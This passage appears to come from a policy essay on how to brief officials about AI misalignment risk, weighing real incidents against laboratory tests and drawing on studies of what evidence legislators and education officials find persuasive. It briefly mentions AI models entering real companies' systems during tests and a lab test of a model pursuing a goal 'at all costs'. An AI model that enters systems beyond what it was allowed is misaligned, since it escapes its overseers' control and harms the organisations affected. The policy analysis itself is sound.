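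Briefings may therefore work better if they begin with what has already happened. Experts disagree about the chance of extinction, but nobody disputes that Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. Nakajima (2021) found that American state and local education officials preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to other kinds of research. If officials who deal with AI are similar, an incident on a government network may impress them more than a careful laboratory test of a model told to reach its goal "at all costs". Researchers might find the laboratory test more convincing because they can control its conditions.

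Relying on incidents is risky because a series of small accidents might not come before the most serious forms of misalignment, and an official who has learned to wait for a local example could wait too long. A good briefing would have to connect the accident to the larger danger, but sceptical officials are likely to resist that step because it depends on a forecast.

Organised opposition is harder to account for. Zelizer chose bills that helped veterans, and only one of the 16 faced a contested vote. Bills on frontier models have faced the AI industry's campaign money and lobbying by the White House. A five-point effect on cosponsorship is therefore weak evidence of how a Republican legislator will act under pressure from the president's staff.

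Such pressure affects what politicians do more than what they believe, and most of the experiments measured only what they did. The Brazilian study also measured beliefs. Up to two years after the session, municipal officials whose mayors had attended gave more accurate estimates of what reminder letters could achieve. Tax officials who had not been at the convention improved too, so the information had spread inside the town halls. This suggests that a briefing on misalignment could have some value even if the legislator then votes against the bill, provided that staff still have the knowledge when the political pressure changes.
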